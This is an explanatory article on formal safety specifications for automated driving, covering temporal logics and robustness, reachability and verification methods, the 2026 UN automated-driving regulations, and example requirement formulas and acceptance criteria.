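# Reachability, collision avoidance and traffic-rule compliance as formal safety specifications for automated driving

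## What is a formal specification of driving?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the system was designed for. Most systems divide the work among four modules. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, braking and throttle commands. Some newer systems use one neural network for most of this work, which blurs the boundaries between modules. The requirements discussed here concern how the vehicle moves on the road, so they apply regardless of how the software is designed.

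A formal specification is a requirement precise enough that any trace either meets it or does not. A trace records the positions, speeds and signals over time in one drive or simulation. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose behaviour is being specified or tested.

"Drive safely" fails that standard because it specifies no quantity to measure and no threshold. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at the kerb at 30 km/h, leaving a gap of one metre. Two engineers watch the recording, and one calls the pass safe because nobody got hurt while the other calls it reckless. They can't use the recording to decide who is right until they have a measurable rule. Under the rule "Keep at least 1.5 metres from every pedestrian at all times", the pass is a violation because the gap was too small.

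A formal requirement can be precise and still be wrong, because someone has to choose its numbers, such as a clearance of 1.5 metres. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, reviewed the field and found no consensus on how, or how far, automated vehicles should follow such rules. Pedestrian clearance is one of their examples. They write that it is not obvious which combinations of distance and approach speed would not look dangerous to the pedestrian.

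### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of languages for statements about how things change over time. A formula starts from atomic propositions, which are true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road". The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine them. Temporal operators then relate one moment to others. The most common are G ("globally", read as "always"), F ("in the future", read as "eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until"). Three driving sentences show them at work:

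- Always below the limit: G (speed < limit)
- Eventually at the destination: F (at destination)
- Slow down until the pedestrian has reached the pavement: (slowing) U (on pavement)

"A until B" holds at a given moment if B holds then or later, and A holds at every moment from the given moment until B does. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) derives the other two operators from "until", defining "eventually B" as "true until B" and "always A" as "not eventually not A".

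Mehdipour and colleagues turn the pedestrian sentence into a standing rule:

G (on road → (slowing U on pavement))

In words, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must keep slowing until that person is on the pavement. A drive with no pedestrians satisfies the formula. Brindise and Langbort (2023) point out in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* that every if–then rule is trivially satisfied when its trigger never occurs, so a pass can mean that the car drove well or just that no pedestrian appeared. Also, if "slowing" means that the speed is falling, a car that brakes to a standstill and waits for the pedestrian breaks the rule, because its speed is no longer falling. The formula therefore has to require "slowing or stopped".

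The pedestrian rule is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses the order of events but not how long they take. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) calls this the practical weakness of a plain "eventually", which puts no bound on the wait.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to temporal operators. "Slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds" becomes (slowing) U≤5s (stopped).

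*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical comparisons on quantities that vary continuously. In STL the speed rule is "v(t) < v_max at every time t from 0 to T", where v(t) is the ego vehicle's speed and T is the length of the scenario. LTL can also contain a comparison such as "speed below 30", but only as a true-or-false label that omits how far the speed was above or below 30.

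STL originated outside driving. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, used it to check simulated memory chips. One of their illustrative requirements is that after a trigger a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The traffic rule "after the light turns red, stop within so many seconds and stay stopped" has the same form. For driving, most of the new work is in defining the quantities. For example, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the gap to another vehicle along the lane, from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the other one. On a bend, this differs from the straight-line distance.

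According to Tumova and colleagues, verification and synthesis problems are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, but generally undecidable for the more expressive STL. MTL is a compromise that has explicit time and still permits the methods based on discrete graphs and games that work for LTL. Mehdipour and colleagues nonetheless found STL to be the preferred logic for traffic rules. They list as one of its main advantages that an STL formula yields a number as well as a true-or-false verdict.

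### Robustness

That number is the robustness of the trace. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it, and its absolute value is larger the further the trace is from the borderline.

If the speed limit is 13.9 m/s (about 50 km/h) and a trace has speed readings of 12.0, 13.5 and 14.2 m/s, the margins (limit minus speed) are 1.9, 0.4 and −0.3 m/s. "Always" uses the smallest margin, so the robustness of "always below the limit" is −0.3, which means the car broke the rule and exceeded the limit by as much as 0.3 m/s. "Eventually" uses the largest margin, so the robustness of "eventually below the limit" is 1.9.

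"Not" flips the sign of a value, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. For "A until B", each moment at which B might come true gives a candidate value, which is the smaller of B's value at that moment and the lowest value of A up to it. The value of "A until B" is the largest of these candidates.

A graded score helps because 13.5 m/s and 12.0 m/s both pass, yet one is much nearer to a breach. A search program can use that difference to look for failures, and a planner can use it to avoid them. Zeng and colleagues value STL because the same formula can supply both the objective for generating test scenarios and the monitor for checking the results.

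The score also does not measure how long a violation lasts. A car that exceeds the limit by 0.3 m/s gets −0.3 whether it does so for a single reading or for an hour. Tumova and colleagues therefore distinguish this "spatial" robustness from temporal robustness, which concerns how delays and advances in time affect whether a formula holds.

Combining rules can also mix units. When "speed below the limit" and "gap above 10 metres" are joined with "and", the robustness value is the smaller of a number in metres per second and a number in metres, a comparison without physical meaning. Zeng and colleagues divide each margin by a nominal scale for its quantity. This preserves the sign, and therefore the verdict, but the size of the robustness value depends on the scales the engineer chose, so comparing values between two studies is risky.

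A formal specification must also define whether a margin of exactly zero meets a condition. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with STL specifications, counts zero as meeting a basic condition, whereas Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, require the margin to be strictly positive.

### Safety and liveness properties

In formal methods, a safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this distinction in *Defining Liveness*, where an execution of a system is an infinite sequence of states and a property is a set of such sequences.

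- A property is a safety property if every execution that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies it.

A driving test produces a finite trace, which can refute a safety property and show when the violation occurred. If a car breaks the speed limit by reaching 14.2 m/s, for example, no later driving can undo the violation. But a finite trace cannot refute "eventually at the destination", because however long the car has been driving, it might still arrive.

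A goal with a deadline is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition. "Arrive within 10 minutes", for example, fails irreparably at the ten-minute mark if the car has not arrived. The end of a recording acts as a similar deadline when engineers evaluate recorded drives. Bartocci and colleagues adopt the convention that "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by the end of the recording, and that "always" holds if nothing has violated it by then. Where a tester cuts the recording can therefore decide the verdict.

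Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give "until" as an example that combines both. The safety part of the pedestrian rule is that the ego vehicle does not stop slowing before the pedestrian reaches the pavement. The liveness part is flawed because it requires the pedestrian to eventually reach the pavement, which the car cannot control. If she stands in the road until the recording ends, the car fails the specification even if it waits for her the whole time. Brindise and Langbort list a "weak until" operator, which does not require the second event to occur. A rule about the car's own conduct probably needs that operator.

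The formal definition of safety does not refer to harm. Mehdipour and colleagues stress that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in the formal sense but not a safety requirement in the everyday sense, since changing lanes is acceptable in many situations, for example before a left turn. The two senses are easy to confuse, particularly in papers that present a proof of "safety", so readers have to look up which undesired outcome the proof excludes.

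### Three meanings of "reachability"

Researchers use "reachability" for three claims about a vehicle: that it cannot reach an unsafe state, that it can reach its destination, and that it can always reach a safe stop.

A safety property can be restated as a claim that the vehicle cannot reach any unsafe state. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a rule that the ego vehicle must keep a minimum clearance from pedestrians at all times. Restated, the vehicle can only reach distances to pedestrians that are larger than the minimum. The two versions are equivalent because the reachable set contains every state that the vehicle could get into from its starting point. If some possible drive breaks the rule, it passes through an unsafe state, which must be in the reachable set. If the reachable set contains an unsafe state, some possible drive leads there and breaks the rule. So the rule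 holds on every possible drive exactly when the reachable set contains no unsafe states.

This restatement replaces a check of infinitely many drives with one comparison between two sets, provided someone can compute the reachable set or a set that contains it. It works directly only for rules that a single state can break. "Never enter the junction without having stopped first" is also a safety property, but the position and speed of a car inside the junction do not show whether it stopped earlier. An engineer has to add a "has stopped" marker to the state before comparing the sets.

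When the set is the destination, the vehicle should enter it. Tumova and colleagues use "reachability" in this sense when they write that "eventually" expresses reachability and "always" expresses safety. The term can therefore refer to a goal in one paper and a danger in another.

The claim about a safe stop is that, at every moment of the drive, some manoeuvre exists that would bring the vehicle to a safe state, usually a standstill in a suitable place. The vehicle may never carry out this manoeuvre. When planned, it is called a fail-safe trajectory. Mehdipour and colleagues describe planners that hold one in reserve in order to reach states that remain safe indefinitely. The vehicle must avoid inevitable collision states, from which every trajectory of the ego vehicle eventually leads to a collision.

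A trace records only the manoeuvre that the vehicle made, so it cannot show whether a safe stop was available. The three logics above share this limit because their formulas each apply to one trace at a time. Branching-time logics, such as computation tree logic (CTL), apply to a whole tree of possible futures and can express "at every point, some way to a safe state exists". Few researchers in automated driving use them. Mehdipour and colleagues suspect that this is because translating natural language into LTL is easier and less prone to error. The safe-stop condition therefore tends to be part of the planning algorithm rather than one of the formulas.

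### Verification, monitoring, falsification and synthesis

Engineers use a formal specification in four ways. Verification establishes that all possible executions of a system satisfy the specification. Monitoring checks one execution against the specification, during the drive or afterwards from a recording. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines falsification as the search for a disturbance in the environment that causes the system to break the specification. Tumova and colleagues define synthesis as automatically generating a system or its behaviour from the specification.

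Verification gives the strongest result but also requires the most, namely a model of the vehicle and everything around it. Bartocci and colleagues argue that no practically exact model exists for systems that interact with the physical world, and that complete formal verification of them is "impossible, if not meaningless". Mehdipour and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify a fully autonomous vehicle offline, during design, because there are too many cases. They propose verifying it online instead, while it drives, and considering only the behaviours that could follow from the present moment. This proves much less, and the vehicle has to produce a new proof repeatedly in real time. Every verification paper in their review dealt with safety specifications, and they judged methods for more complicated rules to be then in their infancy.

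Monitoring takes far less computation because it checks only what happened. According to Maler and Ničković, it catches faults but does not guarantee that the system is correct. Mehdipour and colleagues found that automated driving mostly uses online monitoring, which runs during the drive, because a check afterwards may come too late for the vehicle to recover.

Finding a failure through falsification proves that the system can fail and shows how. A search that finds none is only weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed failures that exist. A discovered failure may also be so improbable that no real vehicle would encounter it. The 2020 survey therefore lists two tasks besides falsification: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that any failure occurs.

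Synthesis can use the same tools as the search for failures. Parameshwaran and Wang wanted a path that satisfies F (goal) ∧ G (not obstacle), meaning "eventually at the goal, and always clear of obstacles". They divided a map into grid cells and allowed moves up, down, left and right. They then ran a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, on the negation of the formula, which claims that no acceptable path exists. If that claim is false, the model checker returns the shortest counterexample, which is the path they wanted. An optimiser then computes accelerations that follow the path while keeping the robustness above a set minimum. The guarantee holds only for the model, which is a known map with stationary obstacles.

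## Which requirements should an automated driving system satisfy?

All four uses of a specification start from a chosen requirement, and governments choose some of the requirements for vehicles on public roads. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, adopted a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and a parallel UN Regulation for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They impose duties such as obeying traffic rules, mostly without numbers, so a manufacturer has to turn each duty into something a test can check.

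### What the UN rules require

The two texts have the same technical content. They apply to every ADS, including those that require a person to take over in some situations (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

An ADS must meet two general standards as well as the detailed duties. It must be free from unreasonable safety risk, and it must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* presents the pair as a central principle of the rules. A system could arguably meet one standard and miss the other. For example, a fleet might drive better than a careful person nearly everywhere, but every vehicle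 might misread the same temporary road sign. The fleet's average performance would compare well with a human's, but the risk at that sign could still be unreasonable.

The driving duties cover nominal situations (ordinary driving), critical situations (an imminent danger of collision) and failure situations (a fault in the system itself). The wording quoted here comes from the January 2026 draft, which WP.29's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved and later amended on points such as fallback and data recording.

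- In ordinary driving, the ADS must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, comply with traffic rules, react appropriately to priority vehicles such as ambulances, and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions".
- When it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to reduce the severity. After a collision it must remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move.
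- When a failure or the edge of the ODD prevents it from continuing, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulators' term for a safe stop.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, summarise most of these duties. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quotes several in order to object to them.

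The Alliance objects mainly to the sentence on collisions, which it calls an unachievable standard because sensors get blocked, other road users behave unpredictably and braking takes distance. The objection is weakened by the wording of the duty, which is not to *cause* collisions. A car rear-ended while waiting at a red light has been in a collision it did not cause. But "cause" is hard to formalize. A monitor can check "never touch another vehicle" on a single trace, but determining whether the ego vehicle caused the contact requires working out what would have happened if it had driven differently, which the trace does not record.

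A proposal for draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving its ADS during testing for approval. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show how it has dealt with the causes in the final system. Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because an ADS does not cause every collision and cannot avoid every one. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping reproduced by Lexploria, has a narrower ban that covers only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

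The duty not to disrupt traffic has a similar problem in borderline cases. Other drivers may have to adjust their speed when a car joins a motorway from a slip road or slows for a traffic light. The UK proposed guidance under which such normal interaction does not break the rule. A formula that counted every braking car behind the ego vehicle as a disruption would therefore be stricter than the regulators intend.

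The requirement for a safe stop is even less specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* and a related GlobalAutoRegs entry, proposed guidance leaves the meaning of a careful driver and the form of a safe stop largely to the manufacturer. The vehicle should come to a standstill with the parking brake on, but the place could be the current lane, the hard shoulder, somewhere beyond the next motorway exit or the nearest parking space. These places carry very different risks, and an engineer who wants to prove that a safe stop is always reachable must first decide which of them count.

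### When the rules take effect, and for whom

The GTR, which GlobalAutoRegs now lists as GTR No. 26, comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template and does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, each member is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the GTR, and to notify WP.29 in writing if it finds it cannot adopt it.

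The UN Regulation, No. 185, comes under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it. These countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can have a vehicle approved once and sell it in several markets. The formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, allows six months for objections (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the Regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. This is later than UN News reported in June, when it said the rules would probably take effect in about a month. As of early December 2026, no manufacturer can hold an approval under the Regulation.

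The guidance will take longer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that GRVA sent a revised draft to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The guidance adds no obligations, but it will influence what evidence an authority accepts.

### The EU, the UK, the US and China

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Regulation 2022/1426, on EUR-Lex, combines performance requirements and tests with manufacturer documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A March 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, added specifications for automated valet parking. *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, from Germany's vehicle authority KBA, describes the authority's role and covers approvals for small production series.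 Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring the UN Regulation into its own approval system soon after adoption.

The test in Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously both "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A Scottish Law Commission report that preceded the Act set out three candidate standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of those consulted thought all three were too low, and the report also records the argument that a standard must be measurable.

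The choice among these standards affects what evidence a manufacturer needs. Average accident figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an ADS could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. To show that an ADS matches a careful driver, a manufacturer that relies on national crash statistics would have to exclude those drivers, and accident records don't always allow it.

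The United States had no federal safety rule for ADS in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective enough for them to do so. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including those with an ADS. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS. The US Department of Transportation sought a three-year renewal of the requirement to report incidents involving ADS.

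According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the GTR draft but has additional and more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a method China had presented earlier for testing compliance with traffic rules. It divides driving into 12 core tasks and assesses them against 398 criteria, using simulation, closed test sites and public roads. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to the itemised list an engineer would want, although a criterion still needs a measurable threshold before a computer can check it.

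### Why the rules have no fixed pass marks

The UN texts "rely more on" management, argument and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 (reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). One reason is that nobody had suitable criteria to include. The Alliance quotes NHTSA acknowledging in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards did not yet exist.

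The variety of systems is probably another reason. Few tests apply to both a taxi that drives at 50 km/h in one city and a lorry that drives only on motorways. A short list of fixed tests would also encourage manufacturers to tune their systems to those tests, and passing them would be little evidence of how the systems behave in the millions of situations outside the list. The drafters also had to serve two legal systems, one in which authorities approve vehicles before sale and one in which manufacturers certify their own. Sidley notes that the GTR is flexible enough for countries to fit it into their own law.

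The rules place three obligations on the manufacturer instead of setting pass marks. It must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks from the design of the ADS through its use on the road. It must write a safety case. After deployment, it must monitor the vehicles and report to the authorities, promptly about critical events and periodically about wider trends. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data.

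A safety case is a structured argument made of claims, reasoning and evidence. The top claim might be that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD, and a claim below it could be that the vehicle keeps a sufficient distance from the vehicle in front on motorways. The reasoning would explain why the chosen distance is enough, given the brakes and the road surface, and the evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. An assessor can then challenge any part of the argument, for example by objecting that the distance may be too short for wet roads or that the simulator may model tyres badly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises June 2026 amendments that require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

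Consumer Reports and the car industry both complain that equivalence to a careful driver cannot be measured. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria for it and independent checks of safety cases. Without those checks, it argues, the safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. For the industry, the Alliance also objects that the duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations creates "an infinite test space" because the text does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance nonetheless supported adoption of the GTR.

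The Alliance would rather use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard. That standard allows for unavoidable collisions, but it sets no numerical limit either. Somebody must still decide how much risk is reasonable, which would reopen the argument about measurement.

Under the draft guidance, manufacturers must explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, but no single method is presumed better than the others. One method compares the ADS with a reference driver in the same situations, using either a mathematical model or data on real people. Another checks the ADS against a list of behaviours that a careful driver shows. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same duty with different methods, which would make their results hard to compare.

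In its comments on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council considers an audit insufficient to check traffic-rule compliance for a vehicle that will drive in several countries. It wants tests on real roads in each country, plus a physical check that the vehicle detects when it crosses a border and adapts. This seems right, because an audit can establish that a manufacturer has a process for loading foreign rules, but the resulting car may still misread a foreign sign.

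### What the technical standards add

Industry standards help to organise a safety case. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian because its camera has failed. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. An example is a car whose camera works but whose detector has never learned to recognise a person carrying a large mirror.

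Much of the risk in learned driving systems is of the second kind, which a specification of behaviour can expose. The trace violates the rule "keep 1.5 metres from every pedestrian" in either case.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, lists the subjects that a complete safety case should address, so that a reviewer can notice what is missing. It does not set pass marks for driving. The Alliance argues that compliance with established standards, such as the two ISO ones, should count towards the UN requirements on safety management where they overlap. That could save a lot of paperwork. But a manufacturer that followed all three standards would still have to decide for itself what distance its car should keep from a cyclist.

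### A catalogue of requirements

An engineer has to make the legal duties concrete and add requirements that customers care about. The table lists eleven common requirements in the temporal logic introduced above, where G means "always", F≤10s means "within the next 10 seconds", and v and a are the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. The numbers are examples and have no legal force.

| Requirement | In plain words | Formula |
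|---|---|---|
| No collision | Never touch another road user or an obstacle | G (distance to nearest object > 0) |
| Drivable area | Keep the whole vehicle on the part of the road meant for driving | G (vehicle outline inside drivable area) |
| Correct side | Keep to the lanes for your direction unless crossing over is allowed | G (in own-direction lanes or crossing allowed) |
| Clearance | Stay at least 1.5 m from pedestrians and cyclists | G (distance to nearest pedestrian or cyclist ≥ 1.5 m) |
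| Following distance | Stay at least 2 seconds behind the vehicle in front | G (gap ≥ 2 s × v) |
| Speed limit | Never exceed the limit | G (v ≤ limit) |
| Red light | Do not cross the stop line on red | G (red → not crossing stop line) |
| Right of way | Do not enter a junction when a vehicle with priority is less than 4 seconds away | G (priority vehicle within 4 s → not entering junction) |
| Safe stop | After a serious failure, stop in an allowed place within 60 seconds | G (serious failure → F≤60s (v = 0 and in allowed place)) |
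| Progress | Do not wait more than 10 seconds when the way is clear | G (v = 0 and way clear → F≤10s (v > 0 or way not clear)) |
| Comfort | Do not accelerate or brake harder than 2 m/s² | G (−2 m/s² ≤ a ≤ 2 m/s²) |

The UN duties do not match the table's rows one to one. "Comply with traffic rules" covers at least four rows, and would cover hundreds if the table included a whole highway code. The duty not to disrupt traffic corresponds roughly to the progress row. The duty to detect relevant objects has no row, because a trace of the vehicle's movements shows only whether it responded to them. The comfort row is there for the passengers and corresponds to none of the UN duties quoted above.

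Most of the formulas are too simple for use on a real road. For example, if a pedestrian walks within half a metre of the ego vehicle while it is parked, the car violates the clearance rule even though it has not moved. The formula G (v > 0 → distance ≥ 1.5 m) fixes this by applying the rule only when the car is moving. It does not cover a car that stops too close to someone, so an engineer may want a separate rule for that.

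Following distance needs a similar exception. The draft EU requirements quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) tell the vehicle to leave "sufficient space" in front, and to readjust if another vehicle temporarily makes that impossible by cutting in. "Sufficient" becomes 2 seconds in the table, or whatever value the manufacturer can defend. For the cut-in, the formula could become:

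G (gap ≥ 2 s × v, or another vehicle cut in during the last 5 s)

This gives the ego vehicle five seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in, but no such allowance at other times. An apparently simpler version, "whenever the gap is too small, restore it within five seconds", would let the ego vehicle tailgate for four seconds, drop back for a moment and then tailgate again.

Some of the terms in the rules are also hard to define. In the rule on keeping to the correct side, "crossing allowed" stands for everything in the law about overtaking, parked cars, roadworks and directions from the police. Even "object" in the collision rule needs a definition. In May 2026 GRVA's experts discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals among "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some of the experts asked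 whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. A programmer who writes the collision rule as a formula has to answer it, if only by setting a minimum size.

Engineers can avoid some of this work by using ready-made formulas, such as those in ScenicRules, but they still have to check that the thresholds suit their vehicle and roads.

### From a formula to an acceptance criterion

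A formula can be used to check whether a single trace is acceptable. To assess a whole system, a manufacturer must also specify the part of the ODD in which the formula applies and an acceptance criterion, which states how often the system may violate the formula and what evidence is required.

If the ODD includes motorways in both dry and wet weather, following distance needs a threshold and tests for each condition, because two seconds may be enough on a dry surface but a wet one requires more. Draft UN guidance suggests judging how well a set of tests covers the ODD by considering the environment, behaviours, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone. For example, a thousand wet motorway drives without a cut-in would not test the formula's exception for cut-ins.

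The acceptance criterion could then be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 drives break the rule. A system that broke the rule in exactly 1 drive in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 test drives without a violation, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05. If the manufacturer observes no violations in 30,000 drives, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. If it observes one, it needs more drives to support the same claim.

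The calculation assumes that the test drives are independent and resemble the driving the vehicle will do in service. Tests that a falsification program selected because they looked dangerous are useful for finding faults, but they don't meet this assumption. The test drives must also use the software version that the manufacturer will sell, or the manufacturer must explain in the safety case why an update hasn't changed the result.

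The tolerable rate should depend on the harm. One hard brake in a hundred drives would annoy passengers, whereas running one red light in a hundred would be intolerable. Britain's "acceptably low risk" of an infraction is an acceptance criterion in this sense, but without a numerical limit. Draft UN guidance likewise proposes analysing a performance problem's frequency and severity within the declared ODD to judge whether it poses an unreasonable risk.

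## How do safety requirements differ from comfort and efficiency requirements?

Safety-derived requirements are meant to prevent harm, while performance-derived requirements are meant to improve the journey, usually by making it smoother, quicker or more energy-efficient. For example, "never touch a pedestrian" is safety-derived and "never brake harder than 2 m/s²" is performance-derived, although both look like limits that the vehicle must always respect.

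### Bounds, averages and evidence

Engineers usually write a safety requirement as a bound. For example, the distance to a pedestrian must stay above some minimum, and beyond a certain point extra distance brings little benefit. Travel time and energy use have no such natural limit, and Mehdipour and colleagues describe them as objectives for the vehicle to minimise. Comfort can take either form. A planner can minimise the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, or treat any jerk above a threshold as a failure.

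Violations also differ in their consequences. A late passenger loses a few minutes, and a quicker trip tomorrow more or less makes up for it, but nothing makes up for hitting a cyclist. So a good average can make up for a bad case in journey time but not in clearance. If a car passes nine cyclists with 3 metres to spare and hits a tenth, its average clearance is still 2.7 metres. The robustness of an "always" formula is not averaged in this way, because it uses the smallest margin in the trace.

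Measuring an average also takes far less data than showing that violations are rare. If trip times on a route have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, 100 trips give the mean to within about 0.6 minutes at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 drives break a rule takes about 30,000 drives without a violation, as calculated earlier. Engineers therefore need very large samples, a deliberate search for failures, or a proof for safety-derived requirements.

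### Two senses of "safety"

"Stay in lane at all times" is, as noted earlier, a safety property in the formal sense but not a safety-derived requirement. The reverse also occurs, since "after a serious failure, eventually stop in a safe place" is there to prevent harm but is not a safety property. The form and the purpose of a requirement are independent:

| | Safety-derived | Performance-derived |
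|---|---|---|
| Safety property ("never") | Never touch a pedestrian | Never brake harder than 2 m/s² |
| Liveness property ("eventually") | After a serious failure, eventually stop in a safe place | Eventually arrive |

Adding a deadline to either "eventually" requirement would move it into the top row without changing its purpose. A proof that a controller meets its "safety specification" may therefore show only that the ride is smooth or punctual.

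Some traffic rules don't fit well under either safety or comfort and efficiency. A rule that reserves a lane for buses mainly serves people outside the car, and breaking it may endanger nobody. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) puts legal and social rules in a separate category, "compliance", alongside safety, comfort and efficiency.

Authors classify arrival differently because they consider different aspects of it. Mehdipour and colleagues focus on logical form and use reaching the destination as an example of eventuality. Shinde and colleagues sort requirements by purpose and put "mission completion" under efficiency. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot arms, separates safety specifications, which must hold throughout a run, from task objectives, which describe its completion. Arrival would be a task objective under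 that scheme.

A safe stop is harder to classify because it can satisfy a safety-derived requirement on one drive and violate a performance-derived one on another, depending on whether anything was wrong with the car. After a brake fault, stopping clearly prevents harm. But Shinde and colleagues define mission completion as reaching the goal without unnecessary aborts or fallbacks, so a needless safe stop is an efficiency failure.

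### Why safety requirements are not enough

A planner given only the safety-derived requirements could satisfy them by keeping the car legally parked. A parked car never runs a red light, speeds, tailgates or hits anyone. It satisfies nearly every "always" rule in the catalogue above, including the comfort rule. The main rule it breaks is the progress rule, because it never reaches its destination.

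Controllers that learn by trial and error could end up with a milder version of this solution. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this possibility in a benchmark of nine industrial control systems, three of which assist drivers. The benchmark compares each system's conventional controller with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The requirements are sorted into five classes. The table shows each class with its requirement for adaptive cruise control, where the ego vehicle follows another car for 50 seconds.

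| Class | Pattern | Cruise-control requirement | Measure over 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | Always | Gap never below the safe distance | Share of simulations that pass |
| Soft safety | Always, but breaches are tolerable | Speed never above the speed the driver set | Average and largest error |
| Steady state | At some point, and then for a while | Gap at least 0.2 m above the safe distance, for 40 s | Share of time in the steady state |
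| Resilience | Whenever disturbed, recover soon | If the gap falls below that level, restore it within 1 s | Share of disturbances followed by recovery |
| Liveness | Eventually | Reach a speed of at least 1 m/s | Share of simulations that pass |

Hard and soft safety requirements differ in purpose more than their names suggest. One soft requirement concerns the set speed, which is the driver's preference, and exceeding it slightly harms no one. Another requires two of the lane-keeping system's tracking errors to be exactly zero at all times, which no real controller could achieve. Both requirements have the form of safety properties, but Song and colleagues measure them like performance, by the size of the errors.

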